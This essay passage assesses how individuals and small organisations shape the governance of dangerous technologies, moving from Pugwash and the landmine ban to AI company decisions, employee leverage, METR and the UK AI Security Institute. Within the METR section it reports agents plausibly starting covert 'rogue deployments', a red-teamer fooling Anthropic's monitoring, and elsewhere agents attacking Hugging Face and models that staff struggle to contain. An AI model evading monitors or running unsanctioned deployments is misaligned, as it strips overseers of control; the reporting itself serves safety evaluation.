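Sceptics can point to other causes. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to limit the planned American system. Soviet delegates needed their government's approval to attend, and a US Senate subcommittee warned in the early 1960s that Moscow was using the meetings for propaganda. Officials eventually had their own channels. Without Pugwash, the superpowers would probably still have limited missile defences, but perhaps later and after spending more on them. Even a small chance of speeding up such an agreement would have justified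 the cost of a few meetings a year.

### The landmine campaign

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as its coordinator. Some of the six cleared mines or treated people injured by mines, so they could describe the harm first-hand. By 1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organisations.

Official talks on conventional weapons ran by consensus, so any government could block a stronger agreement, and they ended in 1996 with new restrictions on landmines but no ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban separately and return to Ottawa to sign it by the end of 1997. In December of that year, 122 countries signed. The campaign and Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize two months earlier.

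This probably would not have happened so quickly without the campaign. But the American government had already stopped exporting landmines in 1992, Belgium had banned them in 1995, and the Red Cross was calling for a ban. Princess Diana's visit to a minefield in Angola in January 1997 also brought enormous publicity. The political scientist Richard Price gives much of the credit to campaigners, while other accounts emphasise Canada and its allies. Both could be right, because the campaign and Axworthy may each have been necessary, like the four people needed to raise Parfit's lift.

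Scholars also disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and many members gave up a weapon they had little use for. The treaty has been weakest among governments that see the greatest need for mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack.

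### The failures that historians leave out

These three cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 campaigns against dangerous technologies succeed, and historians write about 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Someone who read all their books would think that 60% of campaigns succeed, when the true figure is 2%. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough or did well enough to be noticed.

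It also distorts advice about how to succeed. Williams and Rotblat were both persistent, but we don't know how many equally persistent people founded organisations that soon collapsed. To learn whether persistence helps, we would need to compare successful founders with those who failed.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Williams helped found, launched in 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It borrowed many of the landmine campaign's methods, but twelve years later there was still no treaty. The difference in outcome probably had more to do with the weapons than with the campaigners, since armies expected autonomous weapons to become more useful, while many had come to see landmines as dispensable.

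The bias can also work in the other direction, making individuals look less influential than they were. If someone quietly persuades a laboratory to abandon a dangerous experiment, nothing happens that historians would record. We don't know how common such cases are.

Studies of chance events avoid much of this problem. Jones and Olken counted the leaders whose deaths changed nothing along with those whose deaths were followed by a boom. Nobody has a similar list of every attempt to control a dangerous technology, so the three cases can show that small groups sometimes have influence and how they exert it, but not how often this happens.

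### How similar AI is

AI research today resembles fission research in 1939 in some ways. A few teams lead it, each fears a rival will get there first, and one team's results can quickly help the others. But Szilard asked scientists to give up the credit that came with publishing, and AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Someone making a similar appeal today might find it easier to persuade a company to withhold a dangerous technique, but harder to persuade it to share evidence that its model is unsafe.

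The bomb also needed uranium and enormous factories, much as frontier AI needs advanced chips and data centres. Secrecy about graphite mattered because it could lead a rival to choose the wrong materials. Once a company publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training, so they can't make a similar mistake.

Pugwash is a more promising precedent because the United States and China are rivals whose scientists understand AI and could explain its dangers to their leaders. However, people knew by 1957 what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Private companies also own most of the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons. A similar channel for AI would therefore have to reach chief executives as well as heads of government, and its members might be unable to discuss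 their employers' secrets.

Landmines are the least similar to AI. They are cheap and simple, and they had injured thousands of people whom campaigners could bring to meet politicians. A ban could also do a lot of good without the great powers, because each country that joined stopped laying mines on its own land and elsewhere. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI development. Other countries could still agree on rules for the AI systems they buy, which might influence companies that want to sell to them.

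Time may be the biggest difference between these cases and AI. The first Pugwash meeting took place 15 years before the missile defence treaty, and the landmine campaign took five years to get its ban, which was unusually fast for diplomacy. Landmines and missiles changed far less in those years than AI models now change in one. People who want a similar agreement on AI would probably need to start before they know exactly what it should say, and write rules that later members can revise.

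## Founders, executives and employees of AI companies

People inside AI companies can influence the AI transition without waiting for a treaty, because they decide what to publish, what to release and when to train the next model. They made some of these decisions long enough ago that we can now ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### Five decisions that shaped the industry

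In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Within a year OpenAI had used it to build its first GPT model. Google could have kept the design secret, but probably not for long. Its central idea, attention, is a way of identifying which words matter most to the one a model is processing, and researchers in Montreal had published a version of it in 2014. All eight inventors eventually left Google, most of them for start-ups, and would have taken what they knew with them. Secrecy might have delayed Google's rivals by a year or two, which would have affected who led the field more than what the technology could do.

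OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman thought people could still influence who controlled the technology. That December he, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

The founding of OpenAI probably sped AI up. Its researchers bet earlier than Google's on making language models much bigger, and the success of GPT-3 in 2020 encouraged others to copy them. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, founded xAI in 2023. Many of these people would have worked on AI somewhere else, so OpenAI's founders don't deserve all the credit or blame for what followed.

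As a non-profit, OpenAI soon struggled to pay for compute, a problem different founders would also have faced. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the clearest case of one decision affecting the timing of AI. Outside developers had been able to use similar models for months, but a free chat window let anyone try one, and ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million users within two months. Google's managers declared a "code red". By the end of March 2023, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all released chatbots. Very few people made the decision, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the board learned of the release from Twitter.

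Even so, ChatGPT probably brought the boom forward by months rather than years. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022 and would almost certainly have released it in 2023 anyway. Anthropic had an early version of Claude that summer and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. This delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI started it by releasing ChatGPT that November.

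OpenAI's board came close to changing the company's direction when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. One of the interim chief executives it chose, Emmett Shear, had said two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, mostly the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, without a non-profit overseeing them. The directors explained very little at the time, and might have done better if they had told the staff what evidence they had.

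Critics of OpenAI had more success when it later changed its corporate form. In December 2024 the company proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business. Former employees, Musk and campaigners objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to stop the plan, because OpenAI had started as a charity. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control. That October it completed a revised plan that gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares and removed the cap on investors' profits.

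There is no sign that this slowed the research. But the founders' decision to set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 gave two state officials a power over it ten years later that they didn't have over its rivals, even though OpenAI didn't stay non-commercial.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more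 than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that advance its models' abilities.

Amodei and Anthropic's other founders, who together hold a majority of the votes on general matters, are among the people best placed to slow AI down. Investors didn't seem to mind. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the common claim that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down.

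The pause may be less of a sacrifice than it appears. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. If so, the pause made almost no difference. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the first reader's suspicion is right.

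### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The group models a feedback loop in which AI companies use their current AIs to help with research, and the research leads to better AIs that speed up the next round. Delaying pretraining interrupts only part of this loop. Researchers wait six weeks for a better AI, but they can still use the one they have. They also keep finding better training methods, so an AI that Anthropic starts training in January should be better than one it would have started in November.

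Companies can also keep improving their existing models through post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research.

A 42-day delay in getting a new model can set research back by much less than 42 days. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current model does. If Anthropic went without it for 42 days, it would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% comes from working backwards from the answer, and the group's own calculation is more complicated, but the reasoning is similar.

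Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would limit the share of compute companies can spend on making AI more capable.

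| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
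| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research | The period in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

These estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they could all be wrong in the same way. They are more useful for comparing the measures. A short wait that applies to every new model achieves much more than one longer delay, because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model.

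### What the estimate leaves out

A company can make AI safer without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research does not delay dangerous capabilities in the model, but in the main scenario it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows.

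Anthropic's transfer of 100 people could therefore matter more than the delay. If Olson is right that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, and the flight has 300 seats, another 100 people would increase that staff by a third. But some of the 100 will need time to learn the work, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

Even people who want AI's benefits quickly should accept a delay of two and a half days if it makes AI slightly safer. On the assumptions used earlier for a five-year delay, this shorter delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1 in 58,000.

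The estimate also doesn't cover the chance that rivals will copy Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

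Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Companies can copy each other's speed as well as their caution, and they sped up quickly after ChatGPT was released. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining, but we don't know whether Anthropic influenced his proposal.

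The political effect could be larger than either of these if the delay made a law more likely. A chief executive who has already delayed a model can more credibly tell Congress that companies can tolerate a delay. A 60- to 90-day rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, so raising the chance of such a rule by five percentage points would add about three days of expected delay, roughly as much as the original delay.

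But a small voluntary step could make politicians think the problem is under control. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

### Why one company can't slow the field by much

A company acting alone can slow the field only by as much as its lead. Suppose Anthropic would be the first to build a dangerous model and its closest rival would build one 30 days later. If Anthropic delayed its model by 42 days, or even a year, the world would gain only 30 days, because the rival would get there first. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

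The estimate is so low for a reason separate from this limit. Even a company with no rivals would gain little time by delaying pretraining while its other research continued. To gain much more time, a company would have to slow that research too, and its rivals would have to do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic can admit outside evaluators by itself, but that limiting the pace of AI requires other companies and a global slowdown requires governments. He argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time.

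Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would miss out on its benefits.

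American rules could still do some good without China's participation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and sometimes steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

### What gives employees leverage

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers can change what their employers build because their skills are scarce and they can easily find other jobs. Reis's main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

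The Pentagon then turned to other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees changed what Google did without stopping the project. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Later protests against Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel didn't end it, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over the protests. Reis cites some evidence that AI workers resist military work less than they used to.

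A company can usually replace one engineer who resigns, but OpenAI couldn't have replaced 700 in a week. Resigning can also make things worse if the people most worried about safety leave first. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team within days. OpenAI lost an internal critic in Leike, although the field kept a good researcher because he joined Anthropic.

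Employees can also organise without threatening to leave. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI responded by saying the world might need to slow AI development at some point. In the September essay, Amodei used the letter's phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to the letter, but gave other reasons for the change of mind, including an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to speak out, but we can't tell whether the essay would have appeared without it.

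Inside knowledge is the other main source of leverage. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

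"Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, so the report doesn't show what most employees think, but it does show why their knowledge is valuable. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but prevent most outsiders from testing the models. As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The model could still escape or speed up research on an even more dangerous one, and employees might be the only people who knew.

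### What takes leverage away

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's comments about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

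Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule and the rule may have made it hard to give METR an honest picture. Outsiders would need to see the rule and the messages to judge. Colleagues may become more cautious either way, because they can't be sure which conversations are safe. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who talks to one has less protection.

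Secrecy and pay can also work together to silence people. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although refusing seemed likely to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project. Few people would risk so much money. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, staff had a financial reason to want him back, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. But employees who have already sold some shares can better afford to resign.

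People who never consider resigning face less dramatic constraints. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees' ethical commitments were often genuine, but their roles and institutions affected which concerns they could address by changing the systems. Similarly, an engineer at a frontier company may be able to fix a flaw in a test but have no say over the release date.

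Automation could weaken employees more than any of these. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and about as much time as two human researchers had. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%, according to Noahpinion's *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

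That wouldn't immediately make human researchers useless, because a company with both might do better. But a threat to resign would lose much of its force, so employees may have only a year or so left to use it. Inside knowledge could remain valuable for longer, since even one person who sees a dangerous test result can warn others, provided the company still lets people see the results.

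## Small organisations already built around AI

An employee who sees a dangerous test result can do more with it if someone outside the company understands such results and can speak about them. A few small organisations now do this. Others forecast the AI transition, advise governments or sell products that compete with the big companies' products. Most are less than five years old, and few of their founders had any official power over AI, so their record is a better guide to what a newcomer can do than a chief executive's.

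These organisations publish a lot, but a report has no influence if nobody acts on it. The best evidence of influence is a company or government saying what it did differently in response. Even then, somebody else might have prompted the same change a few months later.

### METR and what it measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a small Californian research group. The team, led by Elizabeth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the team became a separate organisation that December. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million from one group of donors. In the six months to August 2026, donors committed around $71 million more. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders.

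METR's best-known work is a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give AI models the same tasks. If a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. Between 2019 and 2024, the leading model's time horizon doubled about every seven months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls the resulting graph "the single most watched measure of AI progress". 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that shares many of METR's worries, so it may overstate the graph's audience, but forecasters do rely on the graph. It is less clear how other people use it, since the same steep line could persuade a minister to regulate AI and an investor to put more money into it.

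METR also studies models that the public can't use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

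As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes. Today's models do much of their hard thinking in writing, so a company that keeps reading it has a much better chance of catching a model that misbehaves.

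### What companies did differently

The clearest evidence that METR changed a company's behaviour comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a published model, so before release, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible and measured how dangerous it became. METR (2025) reviewed the plan for this test and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine of them.

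Several of the 17 recommendations concerned a test of whether a model can correct laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so the result of this one seemed especially important in deciding whether OpenAI would put a model in its "High" risk category. The document OpenAI published with the models has one section on the recommendations the company implemented and another on those it didn't.

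This is good evidence because both sides published it. It shows that a small nonprofit improved the tests. OpenAI still released the models, and nobody has shown that the improved tests came close to changing that decision.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report had the narrower effect of making the report more accurate. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

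METR has probably had more influence through its 2023 proposal that companies commit in advance to specific safeguards once their models reach specific levels of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and said that METR's framework had inspired it. By February 2025, METR could list policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice also calls for one.

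METR shares the credit with the British and South Korean governments, which persuaded 16 companies to promise such policies at a summit in 2024, and a worried company might have written one anyway. What the policies achieve is also in doubt. In a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Dickens complains that a company that fails to meet its own requirement can edit the policy to remove it, and would like the law to make these promises binding.

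### Who decides what METR can see and say

METR depends on the companies it tests. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove agreed kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

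Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

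Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

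Gyges is right that METR has no authority, and METR has never claimed to have any. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to present itself as an auditor or as providing meaningful oversight. But an organisation without authority can still warn the public. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access after a bad result, METR could tell the press and Congress. It would have an audience, since its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate in September 2026.

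METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones, although it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Refusing the money makes hiring harder. Barnes points out that METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, and that the frontier companies want to hire the same people.

Other evaluators do take the companies' money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it evaluates has an obvious reason to be lenient. METR has a weaker reason to be lenient because it relies on companies for access.

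### A British government institute

In April 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That month the technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote a newspaper essay calling for the race to build "God-like AI" to slow down, and in June the government made him the taskforce's chair. Hogarth said the department responsible for it had one full-time researcher on frontier AI at the time. He recruited specialists from leading companies and universities, and that November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when its budget was about £66 million a year.

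Sunak had already announced the money, but a different chair might have set up a committee that wrote advice, as many governments had before. Hogarth's team instead built a laboratory that could test models. The United States announced a similar institute at the same time, and within a year ten governments and blocs had formed a network of such bodies.

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. METR eventually gave up its own tools and moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect, which suggests it had good evidence that the software works. The two organisations influence each other, because the institute is one of METR's donors and partners, and METR has released evaluation software that at least one government unit uses.

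OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have acted on the institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute's staff had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said it restructured part of its safeguards in response to a weakness that British and American government testers found.

These cases are stronger evidence of influence than the gpt-oss review, because they changed the protections on models that people were using. The companies chose which cases to publicise, and both benefit from appearing cooperative. Their own testers might have found the same weaknesses later. Even so, fixing a dangerous weakness a month earlier gives criminals less time to find it.

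The institute relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, since no British law compels them to. A state body has steadier funding than a charity, but it depends on the government's priorities, which can change after an election. The first director of the institute's American counterpart left soon after the change of administration in 2025, and a few months later the new administration took the word "safety" out of its name.

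### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. The group relies on donations and needs few staff. Five people wrote its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research and either kills everyone or leaves a small committee in charge of the world. Its forecasts drew partly on METR's time-horizon measurements. The group has since changed its predicted dates more than once and explained why, which makes its record easier to check than that of a commentator who gives no dates.

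In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an interviewer that he had read the story. Few groups as small as Kokotajlo's have reached such a senior reader. But Vance also worried that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI. Kokotajlo's group wanted readers to fear a race, but the story could also make a politician more determined to win one.

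There is no public sign that Vance or any other official made a different decision because of *AI 2027*. But other researchers use the group's models to test their own proposals, and critics have disputed its estimate of what Anthropic's six-week delay achieved. The group has therefore influenced debate, but it is much harder to trace whether that debate affects a law or a training run, and the group's effect there could be large or almost nonexistent.

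### Workshop Labs and influence through the market

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, founded Workshop Labs to build AI that supports workers instead of replacing them. It plans to give each customer a model that only they control, trained on their data and values. For example, a salesperson's model might learn how that person handles difficult clients, and so help them better than a general model would.

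Drago expects demand for this to grow as automation spreads, because people will pay to keep up with the machines that threaten their jobs. But Drago argues that such companies need to start soon, since once enough people have lost their incomes, companies will have little reason to compete for them as customers.

Workshop Labs could affect the AI transition only if enough people bought its models and it then either grew very large or was copied by bigger companies. Built In's *Workshop Labs*, an entry on a jobs site, lists five employees and openings for engineers to build private, personal models. The entry is evidence that the company is trying, but there is no public sign that its work has led a larger company to change a product or an employer to keep a worker.

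An employer who got hold of a model that had learned how a particular salesperson works could also use it to help replace that salesperson. Privacy therefore matters a great deal to the plan, and customers would need to trust that their privacy will survive a change of owner.

More money doesn't guarantee success either. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which also promised AI that would work alongside people. Investors valued it at $12 billion, but in January 2026 three members of its founding team went back to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Scarce talent is one of the main ways to steer AI, as Drago argues, but the largest companies can usually pay the most for it.

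### Organisations that closed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, when few academics took the dangers of AI seriously. It closed in April 2024. Its former staff say that from 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and that in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Most public information about the dispute comes from the institute's side. The institute seems to have closed because it lost the university's support, not because it lacked money, since one foundation had promised it more than £13 million in 2018.

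Some of the Future of Humanity Institute's influence outlived it. A team there became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is now independent. Jade Leung, who helped to found that team, later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in the year or so before they co-founded OpenAI, which then probably sped AI up. The book may therefore have unintentionally helped to bring closer the technology it warned about.

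The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington that drafted AI safety legislation and lobbied Congress, closed in 2025 after about two years because it couldn't raise enough money. Dickens thinks donors neglect this kind of work, and cites an estimate that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. The estimate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center and so had a stake in the issue. The closure reflects donors' preferences and doesn't show whether the lobbying was working.

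A single donor's failure can hurt many organisations. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for a fund that promised to give at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and other threats to humanity's future. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned. The Alignment Research Center, which then included the team that became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The center survived, but other organisations had already hired people, expecting grants they never received.

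There is no reliable failure rate for new organisations in the field, because nobody keeps a full list of closures and a two-person project may leave behind only a dead website.

### How big the field is

The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The number has probably grown since. Dickens identifies 77 organisations, but counts only those working on AI policy and advocacy or on AI's effects on animals, so the total must be higher.

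Nobody publishes a complete budget for the field, but a rough upper estimate is $330 million a year, assuming each of those 1,100 people costs $300,000 including overheads. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in about three days as the whole field would in a year, and it would spend METR's $71 million in about 16 hours.

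The gap overstates small organisations' disadvantage, because finding a flaw in a model costs far less than training one. A small team carried out the review that changed OpenAI's tests. Money is a tighter limit on work that people are free to ignore. Dickens guesses that donors give more than ten times as much to research as to getting safety ideas adopted through drafting laws and talking to officials.

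Much of the money also comes from a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also backed Bostrom's institute. A founder whose project doesn't appeal to one or two large foundations may struggle to pay any staff.

### What the record supports

MATS, a research training programme that began in 2021, says about four in five of its earlier alumni now work on AI safety. Many of them might have done so without the programme, because it turns away most applicants and picks people who already want to do this work. To measure its influence, somebody would need to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected and see how many entered the field anyway.

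| Kind of influence | Best-documented case | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | METR's study of four companies' internal models | Who acted on it |
| Setting standards | Policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Companies can rewrite them |
| Training people | Alumni of MATS and Bostrom's institute | Many might have joined the field anyway |
| Changing decisions | Fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic after government tests | The companies chose what to report |

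Plenty of evidence supports the first two, and much less supports the others. The decisions that outsiders demonstrably changed were about how to test a model or protect its users. No documented case shows outsiders stopping a company from training a model or persuading it to cancel a release.

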